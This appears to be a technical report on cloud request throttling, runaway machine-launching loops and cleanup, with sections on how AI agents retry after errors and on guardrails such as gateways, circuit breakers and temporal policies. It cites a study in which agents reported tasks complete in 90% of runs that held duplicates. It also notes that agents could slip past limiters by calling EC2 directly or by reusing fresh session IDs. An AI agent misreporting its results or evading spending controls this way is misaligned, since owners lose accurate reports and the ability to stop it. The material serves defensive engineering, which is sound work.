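Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often retries cause duplicates in a simulation called Limbo. Nine language models carried out tasks such as charging customers and starting software deployments, while Limbo introduced faults. Li then added an automatic retry layer between four of the models and the services. When this layer retried timeouts, server errors and throttling errors up to three times, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The share hardly changed when the layer retried only HTTP 429 and 503 errors.

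The harm therefore came from retrying errors that left the outcome unclear, not from retrying throttling errors. The drop would probably be smaller for EC2 launches, because EC2's automatic tokens should cover this kind of retry, while most of Limbo's services don't accept tokens.

When Li let every service accept tokens, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. After delayed launch-style actions, agents repeated 432 requests with the original token, and none caused a duplicate. In two other cases the model made up a new token for its retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates. Agents rarely noticed duplicates. In the main experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

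A tool can instead check whether the machines exist before it tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this greatly reduced duplicates but fails if the check returns outdated information. Li found that agents that checked before retrying after a lost reply had a duplicate rate of 0.8% when the lists were up to date and 13.4% when they lagged. EC2's lists can lag too, so a token is safer there.

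Agents may also pick the wrong token. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told language models that a request had timed out and showed them the original token and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the invalid token "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The prompts were artificial, but an agent reading old logs could similarly come across a token from another launch.

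### Retry storms

A retry storm can keep a service overloaded after the original cause is gone, which researchers call a metastable failure. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a retry storm in a test of software that switches to a backup language model provider when the main one fails. The software sent 100 simultaneous requests to the backup provider, whose limit might be as low as 15 per minute. It retried each refused request after exactly two seconds. At that pace, 100 requests can generate 3,000 attempts per minute, 200 times a limit of 15. The backup provider's limit never reset, and the software crashed. Adding jitter spread out the retries and allowed the limit to reset.

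EC2 probably wouldn't lock out a runaway loop in this way, because refused requests don't use up tokens.

*RetryGuard* (2025) describes a controller that limits such storms. The controller counts failures at intervals, turning retries off after several consecutive counts above a threshold and back on after the same number below it. Like AWS's retry budget, it blocks retries but not first attempts, so a loop that keeps making new launch requests could continue.

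### What AI agents do with a throttling error

Ordinary retry code follows rules written in advance, whereas an AI agent reads the error message and chooses its next step, which might be to wait, run the command again, write its own retry loop or stop. On EC2 it could also switch to another region, where its token buckets would be full.

Rerunning the command is usually enough for a single machine. EC2's request bucket refills completely in 2.5 seconds, so it is normally full again if an agent takes ten seconds to write its next command. That delay works as backoff even if the agent can't interpret the error.

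If the machine bucket is empty, a request for 1,000 machines would keep failing for more than eight minutes, or about 50 commands at ten seconds each. An agent might well write a loop that repeats the command until it succeeds. The loop has no limit on attempts unless the agent adds one, and the agent no longer reads the error after each attempt.

No one seems to have published measurements of how AI agents respond to throttling errors from the control planes of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. The closest evidence comes from simulated services.

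In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents carry out tasks such as booking flights and placing orders while some of their requests failed. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs when the only faults were rate limits, and in 98.75% when the only faults were timeouts. Gupta reports that rate limit errors caused agents to abandon tasks rather than retry, which would be the best response in a runaway loop.

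However, each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is just four runs. The study also used two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and newer ones may be more persistent.

Li tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the faults were 429 errors that included a wait time. Agents created duplicates in 0.4% of runs with a 429 or another fault whose outcome was clear. This suggests current models rarely repeat an action by mistake after throttling. It doesn't show how long they would keep trying, because Li pooled throttling with three other kinds of fault and counted duplicates rather than attempts.

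Agents sometimes repeat a failing step many times. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a test of financial research tasks, reports that models rarely ran out of context window, the amount of text they can process at once. When they did, it was mostly because they kept trying the same tool without success. Throttling probably did not cause these failures, since the benchmark's software handled 429 errors itself, retrying up to eight times.

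A more capable model may not handle failing tools any better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) compared two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. When tools failed, the larger model lost about as much of its score as the smaller. Many of those faults were permanent, though, whereas a throttling error goes away if the agent waits.

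### Retry and step limits in agent software

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. It can retry a failed command before it reports the error to the model. *EffGen* (2026) describes a framework that retries failed tool calls after one, two and four seconds. If all three retries fail, the model receives the error and may try something else.

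In its tests, EffGen also limited each task to five minutes and to between 3 and 20 tool calls, depending on the type of task. An agent could still send 240 requests for a launch that kept failing if it made 20 tool calls, tried each call four times, and the library sent the request three times per try.

A limit on tool calls doesn't limit launches if a single call can run a script. The time limit helps more if it also ends any script the agent has started. EC2's request limits allow an agent to launch 605 machines in five minutes if it launches them one at a time, or 1,600 if it uses the largest batches.

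*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out different responses to short and long waits after a 429 error. If the error gives a waiting time of a minute or less, the harness waits and then retries a few times, while showing the user a message such as "Busy, trying again". If the wait is longer, the harness switches to another model or stops, and tells the user when to try again.

These rules appear to be for errors from the language model's provider. If a harness applied them to cloud errors, it would respond to every throttling error from Azure's newer system with a short wait, but the older system's longer waits (up to five minutes) would have made it stop or switch. On Google Cloud, the same rules could end a loop by accident. Compute Engine uses status 403 for throttling, but the rules treat that status as bad credentials or a missing entitlement and never allow a simple wait and retry.

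## How throttling affects cleanup and other users of the account

A runaway loop uses up allowances that other programs and people also need. It can stop legitimate systems from launching machines and hinder people trying to find and delete the unwanted ones.

### Competing for launches

Suppose a runaway script sends 50 launch requests per second to EC2 without backing off, and a build system in the same account and region needs one machine. EC2 adds two tokens to the RunInstances bucket each second, and the script uses both within 40 milliseconds. A request from the build system that arrives at a random moment has about a 4% chance of getting a token, or 11% over three attempts. Because the build system backs off after each refusal, the script makes far more attempts and gets nearly all the machines. If the script also backs off, their chances are more equal.

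A script that launches machines in batches can empty the machine bucket and then take both new tokens every second, so the bucket won't reach ten tokens while the script runs. If EC2 refuses any batch it can't launch in full, a deployment tool that requests ten machines at once will fail during that time. The tool would do better to request them one at a time.

According to Karpenter's documentation, throttling can make it harder for Karpenter to manage a cluster, because it uses EC2 requests to find existing infrastructure as well as to launch and terminate machines. AWS's own Auto Scaling service presumably avoids this, because EC2 doesn't seem to count its launches toward the request limit. But it still needs room in the resource quota, which the runaway loop may have filled.

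The machines that a loop creates may also send requests. *CloudFormation cfn-init pitfall* (Wittig, 2022) describes "rate exceeded" errors when about 50 machines started together while running cfn-init, a helper program that configures machines managed with CloudFormation. A loop that launches copies of a company's standard machine could cause the same errors for the company's ordinary deployments.

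Throttling can also affect monitoring products. AWS names Datadog and New Relic as third-party products whose requests may count against a customer's limits. If a loop uses up a read allowance that such a product needs, the product's charts may stop updating when people want to look at them.

### Who is shielded from the loop

On EC2, a person responding to a runaway script shares every request bucket with it, even under a different login. But deletions have their own bucket, so a script that only launches machines doesn't slow down the cleanup. If a script launches and deletes two machines per second, one per request, the person can still use three of the five deletion requests that EC2 accepts each second.

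A script that polls too often can prevent a responder from listing machines with the command line tool. The web console may still work, because many of its read requests have separate buckets. However, AWS reserves those buckets for console reads that don't fall into another category, so they don't cover unfiltered lists of machines, which have their own category. Deletions from the console get no separate allowance.

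Azure protects the responder better at the first check, because Resource Manager counts requests per principal and one principal can't use up the shared cap. This only helps if the responder and the script use different identities, which they may not if a team runs everything under one service account.

The compute provider's limits still apply to the whole subscription. A script that lists all virtual machines ten times per second would use up the subscription's allowance for those requests in the third minute, even though Resource Manager allows that rate. The responder could then try Azure Resource Graph, a search service for Azure resources, which Microsoft says has its own limits.

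*Azure Resource Manager Rate limiting and a hint of DDOS?* describes a case under Azure's older limits in which throttling kept a subscription's administrators from performing any operations on their virtual machines.

Google Cloud protects the responder least, because creation and deletion requests share a quota within each project and region. If the quota were 1,500 requests per minute and a loop sent 50 per second, the loop would use it up in the first half of every minute, and deletions would be accepted only if they arrived before then. Listing machines uses a separate read quota, so the responder could probably still see what the loop had created.

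Google Cloud's concurrency limits may also delay cleanup. Google Cloud sets separate limits for creating and deleting machines, but it also limits the total number of regional operations of all types in progress. Thousands of machines still being created could therefore prevent deletions from starting.

### How long cleanup takes

The formula (M − B)/r also gives the time to delete M machines if B and r are the burst capacity and refill rate for deletions. On EC2, terminating the 8,200 machines that a batching loop could launch in an hour takes six minutes in batches, because the first 1,000 can be terminated immediately and the other 7,200 at 20 per second. Terminating one machine per request takes 27 minutes, because the first 100 can be terminated immediately and the rest at five per second.

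EC2 charges for the machines while they wait to be terminated. If charges stop when EC2 accepts each termination request, a batched cleanup adds 360 machine-hours and a cleanup with one machine per request adds about 1,820. At the GPU price of $32.77 per hour, the batched cleanup adds about $12,000 and the unbatched one about $60,000 to the $151,000 charged for the hour in which the loop ran.

AWS allows up to 1,000 machines per *TerminateInstances* request but recommends smaller batches. One incorrect ID makes the whole request fail. If one machine has termination protection, a setting that prevents deletion, no machine in the request that is in the same availability zone is deleted. With batches of 100, either problem affects at most 100 machines. The cleanup still takes six minutes, because the machine bucket limits how fast machines can be deleted.

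Termination is irreversible, so a responder who isn't sure which machines belong to the loop may prefer to stop them instead. StopInstances has a machine bucket of the same size and refill rate as TerminateInstances, so stopping is just as fast. Because the two buckets are separate, a responder who stopped some machines and terminated others could shut down all 8,200 in a little over two and a half minutes. The stopped machines would keep their disks, which somebody would have to deal with later.

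Terminating a machine doesn't always delete everything attached to it. EC2 keeps disks that someone attached after launch, and deleting 8,200 of them with one request each would take another 27 minutes. Some network resources take even longer to delete. A loop can create 1,084 VPC endpoints in an hour, and deleting them one at a time also takes an hour because AWS sets the same limits for creating and deleting them.

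On Azure, virtual machine deletions have the same limit as creations. Deleting the 12,000 machines from an hour-long loop takes 21 minutes, because Azure allows 1,500 deletions at once and then 500 per minute. Resource Manager allows a single principal enough requests for this. According to Microsoft, deallocating a machine, which releases its hardware but keeps the disk, draws on the same bucket as deleting it, so deallocating is no faster.

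Deleting the 12,000 network interfaces takes about an hour if each needs its own request, because the network provider accepts only 1,000 writes and deletes every five minutes. Deleting the machines first makes sense because they account for most of the cost.

On Google Cloud, a script can create 5,000 machines with one bulk call, but an ordinary deletion request removes only one. If the allowance were 1,000 requests per minute (again, an invented figure), sending 5,000 deletions would take about four minutes if nothing else used the allowance.

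Deletion limits apply per region, so cleanup in several regions can run in parallel. If a loop created 8,200 machines in each of ten EC2 regions, a script working in all ten at once could terminate them all in six minutes. Finishing one region before starting the next would take an hour.

### If the loop is still running

A loop that keeps launching machines makes the cleanup longer. The table is based on an assumed launch rate of two machines per second on EC2, or 200 per minute on Azure.

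| Method | Machines at the start | Loop stopped first | Loop still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2, largest batches | 8,200 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| EC2, one per request | 8,200 | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Azure, one per request | 12,000 | 21 minutes | 35 minutes |

Even then the cleanup has to continue, because the loop is still creating machines. On Azure the cleanup may never catch up, because a loop that reuses network interfaces can create 500 machines per minute and, after the first 1,500 deletions, the subscription can't delete them any faster than that. Requests to delete the loop's interfaces also compete with its requests for new ones, since the network provider counts both toward the same limit.

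On Google Cloud, if a loop and a cleanup script each get half of the allowance and every request creates or deletes one machine, the script deletes machines as fast as the loop creates them. If the loop uses bulk calls, the script cannot keep up until the loop reaches another limit.

Deleting machines can let a loop that has run out of quota start launching again. Suppose a batching loop on EC2 has filled a quota of 500 machines. While the quota blocks it, the machine bucket refills to 1,000 tokens, assuming refused launches use none. If someone then deletes all 500 machines, the loop can replace them with a single request as soon as the quota has room.

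It is therefore better to revoke the loop's permission to launch machines before deleting anything. On AWS, a separate service from EC2 manages permissions, so EC2 throttling doesn't prevent the change.

### Deleting a whole group at once

Many loops create machines through a group, fleet or template, and the responder can often delete that group, fleet or template with one request. This saves the responder a lot of work, but cleanup isn't necessarily faster, because the provider still has to delete every machine.

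AWS's *DeleteAutoScalingGroup* describes a "force delete" option that removes an Auto Scaling group and terminates its machines. Deleting the 14 groups in the 2025 cryptomining attack this way would have taken 14 requests. AWS doesn't publish how quickly a force delete terminates machines. For groups that are shrinking, AWS says only that Auto Scaling "dynamically determines" how many machines it can terminate at a time.

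Terminating the machines in an Auto Scaling group one by one can waste time, because the service launches replacements unless someone also lowers the group's desired size. Setting both the minimum and desired size to zero prevents this without deleting the group.

Large EC2 fleets may need manual work before deletion. AWS's *Delete an EC2 Fleet request and the instances in the fleet* warns that deletion might fail for an "instant" fleet, one that launches its machines once and doesn't replace them, if it has more than 1,000 machines. AWS advises customers to terminate machines until 1,000 or fewer remain, and then delete the fleet. For a fleet of 8,200 machines, the manual terminations take at least five minutes. Deleting other kinds of fleet can leave the machines running, so the responder has to check that they are gone.

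On Azure, a responder can delete a resource group, a container for related resources. Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion* explains that Resource Manager then sends a delete request for each resource, waiting where one depends on another. If the network provider's usual limit applies to these requests, deleting 12,000 network interfaces still takes about an hour. Resource Manager retries throttled deletions for 15 minutes by default, so it might leave part of a very large group undeleted. Deleting the group also destroys any legitimate resources in it.

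After the deletions, Resource Manager sends a read request for each resource to check that it no longer exists, so a deletion can also depend on the read allowance. Microsoft documents a case in which Azure rejects a request to delete a Kubernetes cluster because the subscription has sent too many read requests. The only remedy Microsoft gives is to wait for the time specified in the Retry-After value.

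CloudFormation also turns one request into many, and AWS acknowledges that these can exceed the limits of the services that receive them. Still, for the agent that scanned DN42, deleting each copy of its template as a unit would have been much easier than finding the machines, load balancers and other resources separately.

### The outage of October 2012

On 22 October 2012, an outage left AWS customers in the US East region managing machines they couldn't list. It began with a monitoring program on AWS's storage servers that kept trying to contact a server AWS had replaced. Because of a bug, these attempts used up more and more memory until many virtual disks stopped responding.

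At 12:06 PM Pacific time, AWS imposed stricter throttling to keep the control plane stable while customers and its own systems recovered. EC2 still handled most requests to launch and terminate machines, but it rejected many requests to list them. This made the web console and customers' management programs hard to use until AWS relaxed the throttling at 2:33 PM.

This combination makes a runaway loop especially hard to clean up after. The loop can still launch machines, and EC2 would accept requests to terminate them, but the owner can't easily look up the IDs those requests need. Today the owner could get the IDs from CloudTrail's log, which is slower but doesn't depend on EC2's read limits.

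AWS didn't notice the problem because it was monitoring throttling across all customers together. If all customers send the same number of requests, and 5% of them have 80% of their requests refused while the rest have none refused, the overall refusal rate is only 4%. AWS later added monitoring for individual customers and said it would not use the stricter policy again. It also gave affected customers three hours of free use of EC2, its virtual disks and its load balancers.

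### The outage of October 2025

The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how sharply AWS can deliberately slow launches. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a fault in DynamoDB, a database that EC2's launch system depends on. The launch system keeps a lease, a temporary registration, for every physical server and won't place new machines on a server without one. While the database was unavailable, the leases gradually expired.

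AWS repaired the database at 2:25 AM Pacific time, but launches in the us-east-1 region kept failing. The launch system had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. At 4:14 AM, engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the system's servers. By 5:28 AM, every physical server had a lease again and some launches succeeded, though many requests still returned "request limit exceeded".

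The throttling probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because AWS credits the restarts with clearing the queues. New machines then had trouble connecting to the network until 10:36 AM because of a backlog of network changes. AWS began relaxing the throttles at 11:23 AM, more than seven hours after imposing them, and launches returned to normal at 1:50 PM.

A runaway loop in us-east-1 would have created far fewer machines than usual that morning, but so would a company trying to replace failed ones. Some customers of AWS's own data warehouse, Redshift, couldn't use their clusters because Redshift couldn't launch replacement machines, and AWS didn't finish restoring the clusters until 4:05 AM the next day. The launch problems had several causes, so throttling caused at most part of this delay.

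AWS throttled background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, so that programs with someone waiting for the result could run first. It doesn't describe any similar priority for EC2 launches, which would have been difficult to apply because a launch request doesn't show whether the customer needs the machine.

In both outages, AWS tightened its limits to protect the service, not to protect customers from unwanted machines. After the 2025 outage, it announced an improvement with the same purpose, which would limit incoming work in the EC2 systems that distribute changes, such as network settings, based on the length of the waiting queue. A script that launches two machines per second in a healthy region would hardly lengthen that queue, so it would probably continue at full speed.

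## Ways to make request limits stop a loop instead of delaying it

A token bucket can't end a loop by itself, because the total it allows, B + rT, keeps growing as long as the refill rate r is above zero. The loop ends only if the refill stops until a person restarts it, or if the refusals lead someone or something to revoke the loop's access. Customers can try to arrange this in several ways, and a useful test of each is EC2's initial burst, in which a single request can launch 1,000 machines.

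### Setting a lower limit

Suppose an owner needs 15 minutes to react and wants at most 50 unwanted machines by then. A machine bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one every 30 seconds would meet that limit, since 20 + 900/30 = 50. It would cut the burst from 1,000 machines to 20. But the loop would still create 2,900 machines in a day, and a legitimate deployment of 50 machines would take 15 minutes.

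It is unclear whether AWS would set such a limit. AWS explains how to request higher EC2 request limits but not lower ones. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, customers can have a service quota lowered through a support case, but the question was about SageMaker, a machine learning service. A customer who asks for this on EC2 would need to name the machine bucket, because a smaller request bucket would still let through one request for 1,000 machines.

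The lower limit might not last, either. AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange* (2019) describes increase requests that the Service Quotas tool creates automatically when usage approaches a limit. If that feature covers the lowered limit, the loop could trigger a request to raise it.

Google Cloud customers can lower many rate quotas themselves. Google Cloud's *Capping API usage* gives the steps in the console, and Pulumi's *ConsumerQuotaOverride* (2026) documents how to do it from code, though this method can't raise a quota above its default. Customers can't lower or raise Google's fixed system limits.

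Even a quota of one write per minute would allow a bulk call for 5,000 machines every minute. A low write quota also slows cleanup, because creations and deletions share it. At ten writes per minute, deleting 5,000 machines one at a time takes more than eight hours unless the owner raises the quota first. Google Cloud says these caps "aren't designed to act as a project-wide spending cap".

A daily cap would come closer to stopping a loop, since once the loop reached the cap, its requests would fail until the next day. Google offers daily caps for some of its services, but the only one Google Cloud lists for Compute Engine limits requests to add software licenses to 30 per day.

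Some Google services also have per-user limits, which customers can lower but can't add where none exist. A program that acts on behalf of several users identifies each one with a string it chooses. A faulty script that made up a new string for every request would get a new allowance each time.

Microsoft describes no way for customers to lower Azure's request limits.

Lowering a resource quota is usually the better choice where the provider allows it, as Google Cloud does. It caps the number of machines regardless of how the loop creates them, and it doesn't slow deletions.

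### A limiter inside the program

A program can also limit its own requests before sending them. The Go Authors (2020) published an example in the build system of the Go programming language. It has two token buckets for EC2 launches, one for requests and one for machines. For each launch, the code does the following:

1. It takes one token from the request bucket, waiting if there is none.
2. At the same time, it reads the maximum number of machines in the request and takes that many tokens from the machine bucket, again waiting if necessary.
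3. If both steps succeed, it sends the request to EC2. If either fails, it returns an error and sends nothing.

The defaults match EC2's, so a request for 1,000 machines passes through a full bucket without delay. If the owner reduces the machine bucket to 20, the same request fails immediately, because the limiter returns an error for any request larger than the bucket. A script that stops at its first error would then launch no machines.

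A script that asks for 20 machines at a time would only slow down, unless its requests have a deadline. The limiter returns an error if the expected wait would go past that deadline. For example, if the bucket is empty and gains one token every 30 seconds, a request for 20 machines has to wait ten minutes, so a request with a one-minute deadline fails immediately.

The limiter keeps its buckets only in the program's memory, so a restart refills them, and a second copy of the program has its own. It covers RunInstances but not fleets or Auto Scaling groups. An AI agent with its own AWS credentials can also bypass it by calling EC2 directly.

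RunsOn combines its limiter with a cap on the total number of machines. In Fleet mode, the customer sets a maximum for each group of build machines, and RunsOn launches at most 50 at a time by default. After each batch, it checks how many are still needed. If a faulty workflow queued 1,000 jobs and the maximum were 200, RunsOn would launch 200 machines in at least four batches and then wait. The cap stops the growth, but only for machines launched through RunsOn.

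### A gateway that holds the credentials

An agent without cloud credentials can't bypass a limiter. It sends its requests to a gateway, which checks them and passes them to a tool that can launch machines. The gateway can then count machines or estimated cost instead of requests.

AWS sells a gateway of this kind, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway. Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026) reports that AWS added customer-defined rate limits on 6 August 2026. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says customers can set limits for each caller or tool, and that a rate of zero blocks all matching requests. Changes take effect within 30 seconds.

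Ordinary rate limits on this gateway would not affect the burst, because a request for 1,000 machines is still one request. According to AWS, they also fail open by default, meaning the gateway lets requests through if the rate limit service is unavailable.

Temporal policies, which are rules that take into account what an agent has already done, are more useful here. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes one that adds up money transfers over five minutes and refuses the transfer that would bring the total to 3,000. A similar rule could add up the machines an agent has requested in the last 24 hours, the longest period AWS allows, and refuse any request that would take the total above 50. The total includes the current request, so a call for 1,000 machines would fail even if it came first.

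Adding up costs is harder, because the rule can only sum values that appear in the request. If the agent supplies the price estimate and it is too low, spending can exceed the limit. A safer design would offer a separate tool for each type of machine and allow fewer requests for the expensive ones.

The totals are also easy to reset. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session ID. An agent started ten times with a new ID each time could launch 500 machines under a limit of 50. The software that runs the agent should therefore choose the ID and keep it across restarts. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the current sessions, and new ones start with an empty history, so an owner who tightens the rules while a loop is running can reset its total.

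Agents often make several tool calls at once, and a policy that works for sequential calls may fail when calls overlap (InfoQ, 2026). For example, a rule that counts completed launches would miss those still in progress, so it is better to count requests.

A policy could also require approval before each launch. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. If a person gives the approval and each approval covers a single launch, this prevents a runaway loop, but it also removes most of the benefit of automation. It therefore probably makes sense only for large or expensive requests.

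### Limits on AWS's own tools for agents

AWS runs servers that let agents use its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. These servers have their own request limits. For its general server, AWS lists a limit of three requests per second for each account and region, and customers can't change this limit. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS AWS MCP Service Limits* gives ten per second, also fixed, so AWS may have raised the limit.

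Both limits are higher than the two launch requests per second that EC2 accepts over time, so neither slows single-machine launches. Neither affects one request for 1,000 machines. The server also has a run_script tool, and a script started by one call to it might send many cloud requests.

The server for EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, has lower limits. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS Amazon EKS MCP Service Limits* lists a rate of 2 and a burst of 10, neither of which customers can change. But an agent needs only one request to tell Kubernetes to run thousands of copies of a program.

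### A circuit breaker

A circuit breaker cuts off a program after too many failures. For a provisioning loop, it could count throttling errors and revoke the loop's permission to create machines after a set number of errors in a given period. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't describe such a breaker in their throttling documentation, so customers would have to build one.

Suppose a script attempts four single-machine launches per second on EC2 and doesn't retry. The bucket is empty after 2.5 seconds, and EC2 then refuses two launches per second. A breaker set to 20 errors in five minutes trips 12.5 seconds after the script starts, when it has launched 30 machines. If revoking the permission takes another 30 seconds, the script ends up with 90 machines, well below a quota of 500.

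Suppose a normal deployment sends 50 single-machine launches at once and retries each refused launch every second. EC2 accepts five immediately and refuses 45, then accepts two more each second and refuses the rest. The deployment finishes after 23 seconds with 529 errors, but a breaker set to 20 would have stopped it at the start.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem. The breaker has to allow at least 529 errors to avoid tripping during the deployment. The runaway script takes almost four and a half minutes to cause 530 errors, enough time to create 540 machines if the quota allowed them. It would fill a quota of 500 about 20 seconds before the breaker tripped.

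Measuring how long the errors continue works better. The table compares the three rules, excluding the time it takes to revoke the permission.

| The breaker trips after | Machines when the script trips it | Effect on the deployment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors in five minutes | 30 | Cut off at the start |
| 530 errors in five minutes | 540, if the quota allows | None |
| One minute with errors in every ten-second period | 130 | None |

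The third rule would still cut off larger deployments. Launching 200 machines this way takes 98 seconds and causes errors for nearly all of that time.

A breaker that removes a script's permission to create machines should restore it only after a person approves. Without it, the script gets permission errors instead of throttling errors, even if it is still looping. If the breaker restored the permission automatically when the throttling errors stopped, the loop would soon start creating machines again. The breaker should also leave permission to delete machines in place so that cleanup can begin.

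The breaker also needs to receive errors quickly. If it reads them from a log that is five minutes behind, the script in this example fills its quota of 500 before the breaker trips. A breaker in the client library or gateway receives each error immediately. If the agent launches machines only through AgentCore Gateway, the breaker can set the rate limit there to zero. The change takes up to 30 seconds to take effect, which is enough time for 60 more single-machine launches.

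On Azure, the breaker has to check more than the HTTP status. If it counted every 429 as throttling, it could stop a deployment because another operation had locked its network.

The breaker does not stop the 1,000-machine burst, because EC2 accepts the request and returns no throttling error. It also misses slow loops and programs that pace their own requests. Adding a client-side limiter that keeps launches just below EC2's rate would therefore prevent the breaker from tripping.

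### Throttling metrics as a warning

Throttling data can also trigger an alert to a person without cutting anything off, so false alarms do less harm. The three providers provide this data in different ways.

EC2 sends request and throttling metrics to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, where customers can set alarms on them. An alarm on RunInstances is more useful than one on all EC2 requests, because status checks cause a lot of harmless throttling. AWS's MCP server is harder to monitor this way because, according to AWS, its request count leaves out requests that AWS throttles before they reach the server. The count can therefore stay level while an agent sends more and more requests.

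On Azure, a program could stop when the response header x-ms-ratelimit-remaining-subscription-writes shows too few writes left. Only the program that sent the request receives the header, so the owner won't see it unless the program records it. Microsoft's command line tools show it only in debug output. A script that sends five writes per second would hardly reduce the number, since Resource Manager restores ten writes per second.

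Google Cloud reports how much of each rate quota a project has used, and customers can set alerts for individual regions. Google Cloud's *Migrate API quotas from global metrics to regional metrics* says that customers must update alerts themselves when Google moves regional requests to new metrics. An alert still set on the old metric could fail to fire when a loop creates machines in one region.

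These measures give almost no warning of a bulk call, because it can create everything in one request without any throttling errors. An alert on the number of new machines would catch it, but might arrive after the machines have started.

### A separate account for each agent

Giving each agent its own AWS account or Google Cloud project keeps a loop from using up other programs' request allowances. It also makes cleanup safer, because everything in the account or project belongs to that agent.

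The disadvantage is that each account has its own allowance, so ten agents with the same fault could launch 10,000 machines on EC2 at once. An agent with access to all ten accounts could do this alone. Each agent should therefore have credentials for only one account, which takes some care if the company manages all the accounts with a shared administrator role.

The company can also limit the damage by dividing its resource quota among accounts. If it needs room for 5,000 machines, it could give each of ten accounts a quota of 500. A faulty agent that requested 1,000 machines would then get at most 500, and possibly none if the request required all 1,000. New accounts may already have some of this protection, because AWS says that new or little-used accounts can have quotas below the default.

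On Azure, giving each agent its own principal only partly solves the problem, because one agent can still use up the compute and network limits that all principals share. Giving each agent its own subscription avoids this, but each subscription adds another full set of limits.

### AWS Lambda's recursive loop detection

AWS has built a control that stops loops in Lambda, its service for running small programs called functions. The control counts how many times one event has led to another, so it works regardless of how fast the loop runs.

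A typical case is a function that reads a message from a queue and mistakenly writes its result to the same queue, which starts the function again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, each message carries a count of how often the chain has started the function. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. A loop that runs once an hour would therefore stop after about 16 hours, while a function that handles thousands of unrelated messages per second could continue.

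Lambda blocks only the chain that has reached the limit. A different event can still start the function, and if that event also leads to a loop, Lambda has to detect the new chain separately. The queue may keep resending the blocked message, but Lambda rejects it each time until the retries run out. The queue then moves the message to a queue for failed messages, if the customer has set one up.

Lambda seems to count runs separately along each chain of messages, so a function that writes two messages every time it runs could run many more times before all its chains stop. If Lambda allows 16 runs in each chain, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵, or 65,535 runs.

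Loop detection also has some exceptions:

- It works only for loops that stay within Lambda and a few other AWS services, including two for messages (SQS and SNS) and the storage service S3. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through the database DynamoDB, for example.
- The function has to use a recent enough version of an AWS client library, because the library updates the count.
- Customers can turn detection off for functions that are meant to loop. This also turns off the metric for blocked runs.
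- The email and dashboard notices can arrive up to three and a half hours late, although the metric updates immediately.

AWS (2023) introduced the feature for loops involving SQS and SNS. In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions.

Lambda's loop detection is free and on by default, but it would rarely stop a loop that creates machines, because EC2 isn't a supported service. If a function launches an EC2 machine, the machine crashes, and the crash starts the function again, Lambda can't detect the loop. Lambda also keeps no count for a script that runs elsewhere. Even in a supported loop, a function that requests 1,000 machines gets them on its first run if the quota allows it.

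When AWS detects a loop, it recommends clicking the "Throttle" button, which limits the function to zero copies running at once. Events then can't start the function until someone raises the limit.

An EC2 version of loop detection would have to link each launch to the task that caused it. A gateway's session ID could do this if the gateway's operator controlled the ID. The gateway could then refuse further launches once a task had requested its 50 machines, however slowly the requests came.
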